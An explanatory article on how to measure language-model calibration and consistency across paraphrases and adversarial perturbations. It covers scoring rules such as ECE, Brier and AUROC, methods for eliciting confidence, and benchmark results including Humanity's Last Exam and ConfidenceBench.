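# Measuring calibration under adversarial perturbation and answer consistency across paraphrases

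## What calibration and consistency mean, and what accuracy leaves out

A question-answering system is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. It is consistent when it gives the same answer to the same question in different words. Both properties matter for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Developers mostly compare these models by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with known answers. A typical benchmark words each question only one way and counts only right and wrong answers. A model can therefore keep its score even if its answers change with the phrasing or its confidence has little to do with how often it is right.

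### The basic terms

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies an answer and stands for the probability that the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration of calibration: out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

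Calibration describes groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was accurate. Guo and colleagues note that perfect calibration is impossible in practice, so researchers measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. This gap matters whenever someone acts on the confidence score. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a system for diagnosing disease should pass a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low, which only helps if its low-confidence diagnoses are often wrong.

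A perturbation is any change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a typing error or a new layout. A paraphrase is a perturbation that rewords the question. Different phrases rarely mean exactly the same thing in ordinary language, so *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses "quasi-paraphrases", pairs such as "originally aired on" and "premiered on" that are close enough in meaning to be used to ask for the same fact. A question and its checked paraphrases form a wording set, and consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer across that set.

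Two answers can differ without contradicting each other. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as contradictory birthplaces for one person, but not a city and the country it is in. They also exclude questions with several right answers, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another has made no mistake. Their definition of consistency doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

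### One question in two wordings

Suppose a user asks a model "On which network did *Seinfeld* originally air?" and gets the correct answer, NBC, at confidence 0.9. Another user asks "On which network did *Seinfeld* premiere?" The table gives four replies the second user might get.

| | Confidence kept | Confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer kept** | NBC, 0.9 | NBC, 0.5 |
| **Answer changed** | ABC, 0.9 | ABC, 0.3 |

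If the model answers NBC with 0.9 confidence again, the rephrasing has changed neither its answer nor its confidence, which is what anyone relying on the model would want. This consistency doesn't prove the answer is right, since a model that answered ABC with 0.9 confidence both times would be just as consistent.

A person who reads only the answer won't notice that the confidence in NBC is 0.5, but the low score causes problems for anyone who uses it. If a fact-checking desk sends every answer below 0.7 to a human reviewer, that person will review NBC when the question contains "premiere" but not when it contains "originally air", although the answer is the same and equally correct both times.

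ABC at 0.9 is the worst of the four replies. At least one of the two users has a wrong answer, and neither can tell from the reply. The programme had only one original network, so the probabilities of NBC and ABC cannot add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.8. Across many such pairs, the model could be right at most half the time while reporting a confidence of 0.9. An evaluator can detect this overconfidence without knowing which network is correct.

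ABC at 0.3 is still a wrong answer, but the low confidence gives the user a reason to look it up, and someone who asked both ways would have grounds to prefer NBC. The change in confidence is useful because it favors the correct answer, which it would not have done if the model had put 0.3 on NBC and 0.9 on ABC. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ask that confidence stay the same when the answer's meaning stays the same and change when the meaning changes, because a different answer may well differ in correctness.

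### Properties that come apart

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank in a sentence, and their examples show that consistent answers can be wrong and inconsistent answers can include the right one. The large version of BERT named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings shown, though the correct answer is Yahoo. It correctly gave Cardiff as the capital of Wales all three times. For the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, it gave Amsterdam, which is correct, and then Madagascar and Luxembourg. The researchers also scored a baseline that always returns the most common answer for the type of fact in question. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

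Accuracy and consistency tend to rise together in real models. Elazar and colleagues report correlations between the two of 67% to 82%, depending on the model. But a high value on one does not guarantee a high value on the other, so an evaluator has to measure both.

A model can also have either calibration or consistency without the other. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, with a confidence of 0.5 every time. If it gets only questions 1 to 50 right in the first wording and only questions 51 to 100 right in the second, it is perfectly calibrated in each wording, because half its answers are right, but it contradicts itself on every question. A model that gives the same answer in both wordings, always with a confidence of 0.99, and is right 60% of the time is consistent but overconfident.

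Xia and colleagues made a related point by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question's difficulty set the chance that any answer to it was right. One artificial source of confidence assigned 0.5 to every answer, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.00. Another assigned each answer the question's chance of success, without looking at the answer itself. Its gap was 0.01, and it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. Those results are respectable by the usual measures, even though the source would assign the same confidence to two contradictory answers to one question.

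Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions, so calibration can't be inferred from an accuracy score. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, an old design with 5 layers, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. ResNet, a newer design with 110 layers, was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Within one training run, they also found that the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse. They do not claim to have proved the cause, and the pattern in image classifiers of that period may not hold for language models.

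### What a steady accuracy score can conceal

Accuracy can stay the same while individual results change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator then rewords all of them. The model now gets 100 of the 700 wrong and 100 of the other 300 right, so its accuracy is still 70%. If $G$ of $N$ questions go from wrong to right and $L$ go from right to wrong, accuracy changes by $(G-L)/N$, here zero, while the share of questions whose result changed is $(G+L)/N$, here 20%. When accuracy is 70% both times, the share of questions answered correctly both times can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Neither $G$ nor $L$ counts a switch from one wrong answer to another.

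Gains and losses from rewording roughly cancel over many questions because the benchmark's wording was not chosen to suit one particular model, so a reworded question is about as likely to help as to hurt. A model trained on the benchmark's exact wording would be an exception, with more losses than gains. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the cancelling pattern "offsetting errors" and reports one model with no net change in accuracy, even though its grade on 23% of questions differed between the original wording and the majority of wordings.

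The calculation of accuracy leaves out confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but of the questions each model chose to answer, it got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, the totals per 100 questions are −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Choosing whether to answer can express only two levels of confidence. A number from 0 to 1 lets each user set the cut-off according to how much harm an error would do.

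### Natural rewording and adversarial search

An evaluator can choose perturbations by natural rewording or by adversarial search. In natural rewording, the evaluator imitates users by collecting or writing ordinary paraphrases, without looking at how the model responds to them. In adversarial search, the evaluator looks for the change that does the most damage. If $\ell$ is the harm that a rewording does, natural rewording estimates the average of $\ell$ over the ways people phrase a question, and adversarial search looks for the maximum of $\ell$ over all permitted rewordings. The average indicates how often ordinary users will run into trouble, but if someone is trying to cause the failure, the maximum is what matters because it measures how bad the harm can get.

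The difference is largest for rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so their results would almost never distinguish this system from one that never fails. A good search may find the failure quickly. An attack's success rate therefore doesn't measure how often users will get a bad answer, even if the attack succeeds on nine questions out of ten.

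In practice, the line between adversarial and natural rewording is less clear. An evaluator who draws twenty paraphrases and reports the worst result has already run a small search for the worst case. "Natural" paraphrases are also often written by a machine. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, write theirs, then filtered out any that failed checks on meaning. They expect real users' wording to cause at least as much instability because it is more varied. That is plausible, but testing it would require a sample of what users type.

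### Where the tests came from

The adversarial approach began in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. Finding the smallest change exactly was too hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the wrong label. This method produced misclassified images for every network they tried, using changes that people could hardly see. They called these images "adversarial examples", and many of them also fooled other networks they had trained separately.

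The researchers in that paper compared the search with random noise. They added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. The changes found by the search were about one sixteenth as large on average, but accuracy on those images was 0%. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, later showed mathematically how a classifier can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to worst-case changes. However, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, present evidence that errors under noise and adversarial examples have a common origin, and conclude that work on one should help with the other. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses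 it for a standard family of image networks. Attacks that target a classifier's confidence without changing its answer grew out of the same line of work.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language systems. Its invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the output and count any change in the output as a failure. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, in which programmers who do not know a program's correct output check how its outputs on related inputs compare. Invariance tests take less work to create because the tester does not need to know the right answers. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes them, so CheckList also includes tests with known answers. Two models for spotting duplicate questions, both about 91% accurate on the usual benchmark,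 failed roughly 13% of the tests in which a synonym replaced a word. Google's commercial service for judging the sentiment of a text failed 20.8% of the tests in which one place name replaced another.

Elazar and colleagues then applied the idea to factual knowledge. They compiled ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who owns a company. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed that 95.5% of the paraphrases were valid. For each fact, the researchers measured consistency as the share of pattern pairs on which the model gave the same answer. BERT-large was 48.1% accurate on the original patterns and 61.1% consistent, and it gave the right answer in every wording for only 29.5% of facts. These figures are somewhat inflated because the model was limited to answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. Consistency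 also varied widely by kind of fact, at 92% for capitals and 44% for ownership.

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the test beyond English and found considerably lower consistency in the other languages. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the ParaRel data but kept the same principle. All three studies had models fill in a blank. Faghih and colleagues had models write free-form answers, which is closer to how people use language models now but makes it harder to decide whether two answers agree.

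## Getting a confidence figure from a model and scoring its calibration

Guo and colleagues tested image classifiers that output a probability for every category, so each answer came with a confidence. A language model outputs text, so an evaluator measuring its calibration first has to obtain a number from 0 to 1 for each answer. The methods for doing this need different kinds of access to the model, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer.

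### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a product of about 0.65. This method needs the token probabilities, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that developers of commercial models often don't release them.

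The product of the token probabilities depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. If a model gives "NBC" a probability of 0.5 and "the NBC network" 0.4, it has put 0.9 on NBC, but neither version scores above 0.5. Long answers also tend to score lower than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the model may copy it out with a probability near 1 even if it is wrong.

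An evaluator can reduce the wording problem by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This method takes a second call to the model and still requires token probabilities. It also relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so a model that names ABC because it learned a false association between *Seinfeld* and ABC will probably judge that answer true as well.

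Asking a model to state its confidence works on any model because it requires only the text output. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained the scale in the prompt: 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. However, the number is itself generated text, and they caution that it may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request.

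There is some evidence that a model's stated confidence leaves out information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' internal states as points in a space of many dimensions. One direction in that space tracked whether the answer was right and was well calibrated, while another tracked the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. According to the same paper, training on human feedback pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. Even so, stated confidence may be the better choice for models trained this way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which it was more reliable than the models' output probabilities.

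The timing of the request matters too. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, so the number can depend on everything it has written. If the evaluator asks before the model reasons, the number is a forecast of whether the model will succeed, based only on the question. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different estimates for that reason. A model might reasonably give 0.4 before it works through a problem and 0.95 after finding a solution it can check.

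Another method that needs only text is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the most common answer appears. If 16 of 20 samples say NBC, the confidence in NBC is 0.8. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, report that a stable signal usually takes 10 to 40 runs per question. For free-form answers, the evaluator also has to decide which samples mean the same thing. The main weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake, and if all 20 samples give the same wrong answer, the confidence is 1. Jawad and Caragea object that repeated sampling tests a model only against its own randomness, not against an outside challenge. An evaluator can also vary the question's wording between samples, so that consistency across the different wordings provides the confidence figure.

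The remaining methods train a second system to predict whether an answer is right. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes the model's internal states as input, so in practice it usually requires a model whose weights are public. An auxiliary model can use the text of the question and answer alone, so it also works with commercial models. Both need answers already marked right or wrong, and what they learn from one set of questions may not carry over to another. They may also learn which questions are hard for the model without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

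Calibration depends on both the model and the method used to get confidence from it. The same model can be overconfident when it states its confidence but well calibrated when a probe estimates it, so a published calibration score means little without the method.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose an evaluator has $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

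$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\text{confidence}_b$ is their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins because it compares each confidence directly with the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both scores, lower is better and 0 is perfect. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If there are $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones,

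$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve.

In this example, a model gives ten answers, five at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. It is overconfident by 0.3 in the first group and exactly calibrated in the second, so its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$. In the first group, each right answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for a total of 1.65. The second group adds 1.20, so the Brier score is $(1.65 + 1.20)/10 = 0.285$. For AUROC, there are $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a right and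 a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs and lower confidence in another 6. The other 12 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is $(6 + 6)/24 = 0.5$.

Replacing all ten confidences with 0.6, the overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24 but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which the six right answers get 0.99 and the four wrong ones get 0.98, so all ten fall in one bin.

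| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 0.99, wrong ones at 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |

The last source of confidence scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one, so the right cut-off would catch every error. But it is badly overconfident, so a score of 0.98 overstates the chance that an answer is correct.

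### Why a perfect ECE can be uninformative

A user who sees 0.6 beside all ten answers can't tell which ones to check. The ECE is correctly zero because 60% of the answers are right, but it describes only the group as a whole. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, the source that assigned 0.5 to every answer was such a case, with a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

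The Brier score reacts to both problems. When all the answers in each bin have the same confidence, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b)^2 \;+\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{accuracy}_b\,(1-\text{accuracy}_b)$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second shrinks as the bins separate right answers from wrong ones, and reaches 0 when every bin is either all right or all wrong. For the original ten answers, the two parts are 0.045 and 0.24. Setting every confidence to 0.6 reduces the first part to 0 but leaves the second at 0.24, because neither set of confidences separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

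The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $c$, and the other term is smallest when $c = p$. Reporting a confidence above or below $p$ therefore makes the expected score worse.

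Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reward a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of its questions and a 0.5 chance on the other half. It could report those probabilities or report 0.7 every time, and over many questions its ECE would approach 0 either way. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.17 with the separate probabilities and 0.21 with the constant. A developer who selected models by ECE alone would therefore have no reason to prefer the more informative one.

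AUROC also has a weakness, because a source of confidence can score well by recognising hard questions. One source in the simulation by Xia and colleagues gave each answer either 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely on easier questions. It never used the answer, and its ECE was 0.33, but its AUROC was 0.67. For the same reason, an evaluator can raise a model's AUROC by adding some very easy questions and some impossible ones, so AUROC scores from benchmarks with different mixtures of easy and hard questions are not comparable.

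Brier scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 gets 0.0475, while one that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 gets 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated and neither's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A useful reference is $a(1-a)$, the score a model would get by reporting its overall accuracy $a$ every time. A model with a higher score than this would have done better to report that constant.

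### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. If all five answers at 0.6 in the ten-answer example were right, the model would be underconfident by 0.4 in that group and overconfident by 0.3 in the other. With a separate bin for each group, its ECE would be 0.35. With one bin covering both, the average confidence would be 0.75, the accuracy 0.8 and the ECE 0.05.

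Narrow bins have the opposite problem because each holds fewer answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 60% of a small bin right, and ECE counts every deviation as error, whichever way it goes. With five answers at a true probability of 0.6, the average gap is 0.17, and with five at 0.9 it is 0.12. A perfectly calibrated source would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.14 in the original example, so the observed 0.15 is almost no evidence of miscalibration. In a larger bin of $n$ answers with true probability $p$, the average gap due to chance is roughly

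$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 0.02 for 500 answers at 0.6. Quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

The upward bias of ECE in small samples matters most when an evaluator compares scores from samples of different sizes, because the smaller sample tends to look less calibrated. A simple check is to keep the confidences, draw each outcome at random as if its confidence were the true probability, and recompute ECE, repeating this a thousand times with new draws. An observed ECE within the range of simulated values is not evidence of miscalibration. The Brier score also varies by chance, but a small sample doesn't raise it on average.

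Equal-width bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, work badly when confidences cluster. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all the confidences from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, which leaves the middle bins almost empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers, which Xia and colleagues use, avoid this problem. But models tend to give round numbers, and if 300 answers share a confidence of 0.95 and each bin holds 100, the evaluator has to split identical confidences arbitrarily.

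Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over answers of similar confidence. The weights decrease gradually as the difference in confidence grows, so an answer doesn't switch bins when its confidence moves from 0.699 to 0.701. The choice between ordinary and smooth ECE can change the size of the gap between models. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ordinary ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086, a gap of 0.017. Their smooth ECEs were 0.059 and 0.115, a gap of 0.056.

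The Kolmogorov-Smirnov error also does without bins. The evaluator sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of confidence minus outcome. The error is the largest distance of this total from zero, divided by the number of answers:

$$\text{KS} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i - y_i)\right|$$

Answers with the same confidence enter the total together. The original ten answers give an error of 0.15, the same as their ECE. In the version where all the answers at 0.6 are right, the total reaches −2 after the first group and rises to −0.5 after the second, so the error is 0.2. This shows the miscalibration more clearly than the 0.05 from one wide bin, but it is lower than the 0.35 from separate bins because overconfident and underconfident groups still partly cancel.

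Two other variants give more weight to large gaps. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, and maximum calibration error reports only the worst bin. For the original ten answers, RMS error is 0.21 and maximum error is 0.3, against an ECE of 0.15. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE, so one paper's RMS error can't be compared directly with another's ECE. None of these measures gives the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

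### What to do with refusals

Sometimes a model declines to answer, or a program can't extract an answer from its reply. Dropping those questions favours models that refuse the hard ones. The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA declined very different shares of the questions, so scoring calibration only on answered questions would compare them on very different sets.

Counting a refusal as a wrong answer at confidence 0 gives it a squared error of 0, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect Brier score. Instead, ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, the chance rate for their four-option questions. Its expected squared error is 0.1875, so a refusal scores better than a confident wrong answer and worse than a confident correct one.

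Treating every refusal as an admission of ignorance isn't always accurate. Most refusals on ConfidenceBench were for questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were related to copyright. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of its attempts. Free-form questions add another difficulty because they have no obvious chance rate. An evaluator can report the share of questions each model answered and compare models on the questions they all answered, though that shared set may be easier than the whole.

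### How well calibrated current models are

The most widely published calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reported RMS calibration error in percentage points. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 points. GPT-5, released after the exam, answered 25.3% correctly, with an error of 50 points.

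Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard has more recent figures. In late November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39. The second had an accuracy of 46.50% and an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. The third was almost as accurate as the second, at 46.44%, but its error was 51. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists Scale's May 2026 figures by model, identifies the model with 46.44% as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An entry with only 20.32% accuracy had an error of 34, lower than the top entry's.

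These errors have fallen over time, but part of the fall is a side effect of higher accuracy. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy, so its error would shrink as it got more questions right. The last column of the table gives 100 minus each model's accuracy for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
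|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

By this comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did little better than a model that was always certain. Its calibration error is far below GPT-4o's mainly because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5's confidence was more informative, despite its much lower accuracy. The second entry on the leaderboard had an error of 20, compared with about 54 if it had always been certain, so good calibration on these questions is at least partly achievable.

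Humanity's Last Exam probably exaggerates overconfidence, especially in older models. Its organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. This makes the tested models look overconfident even if they were well calibrated on the full set of submissions, because it removes the right answers that would have justified their confidence. Newer models weren't used in the selection, so it should affect them less. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated that finding.

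A model could have a low calibration error on the exam and still make things up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the exam gives no credit for "I don't know" and that its calibration error assesses only the probability a model attaches to an answer after giving it. A model that invented an answer to every question, got them all wrong and gave each a 0% chance of being correct would have a calibration error of zero.

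Results on ConfidenceBench are more favourable. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, and one researcher wrote them all without help from a language model. They cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 three times each. They also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The fourth column below is the Brier score each would have got by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence.

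| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
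| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence improves more on a constant confidence value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than reporting 0.69 every time, though it may still have ranked answers usefully, with overconfidence cancelling the benefit. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing options at random and reporting 25% confidence. Their answers were still preferable to random ones, so a Brier score needs an accuracy figure next to it.

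The small differences in this table are not reliable. With 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance if its confidence were spread evenly, and somewhat less if it bunched near 0 or 1. The best models have ECEs of about that size. Repeating the same questions three times measures how much a model's output varies between runs, but not how the ranking would change with 200 different questions. The large differences are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an ECE of 0.344, was clearly overconfident, although it was one of Google's newest models in the study.

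Difficulty explains part of the contrast between the two benchmarks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Humanity's Last Exam consists almost entirely of hard questions, so it should show more overconfidence than a broader test. But low accuracy doesn't always bring overconfidence. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, the best models tended to report 25% confidence and were right more often than that. Those questions are obviously unanswerable, whereas a hard exam question may look solvable, and a model that reaches a plausible but wrong solution has no reason to lower its confidence.

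In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove, and estimate its chance on each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't in about 71% of pairs. The selection probably made ranking harder, because it left out every conjecture that the model judged itself unlikely to resolve.

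## Writing test rewordings that keep the meaning

A consistency test assumes that every wording in a set has the same right answer. If a paraphrase changes the question, the test penalizes a model for correctly changing its answer. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and the same question with 24 = 3p, which differ by one character but have the answers 12 and 8. The test would score a model that answered 12 both times as consistent, even though its second answer is wrong.

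### Kinds of perturbation

The table lists common perturbations, roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| Perturbation | Why the answer should stay the same | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Readers can still tell which word the writer meant | The error produces another real word or number, such as 1918 for 1981 |
| Prompt format | Capitals, spacing and labels carry no information | They do carry information, as in program code or "US" and "us" |
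| Synonym swaps | The new word means the same as the old one | The synonym belongs to a different sense of the word |
| Reordered answer options | The options themselves are unchanged | One option refers to others by position, such as "both A and B" |
| Full paraphrase | Both sentences ask for the same fact | The new sentence adds, drops or narrows a condition |
| Added irrelevant text | The extra text has no bearing on the answer | The extra text makes the question ambiguous |

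Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that misspellings preserve meaning as long as human readers can correct them. They add that the right answer can change even when the meaning doesn't. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. An evaluator therefore has to check that each perturbation preserves both the meaning and the correct answer.

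Format changes are the easiest to defend as keeping the meaning because the words stay the same, but Faghih and colleagues cite a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. When options are reordered, the evaluator has to compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters, since the same answer may have a different letter.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Of 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but WordNet also offers "urge", which fits only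 when "recommend" means "advise".

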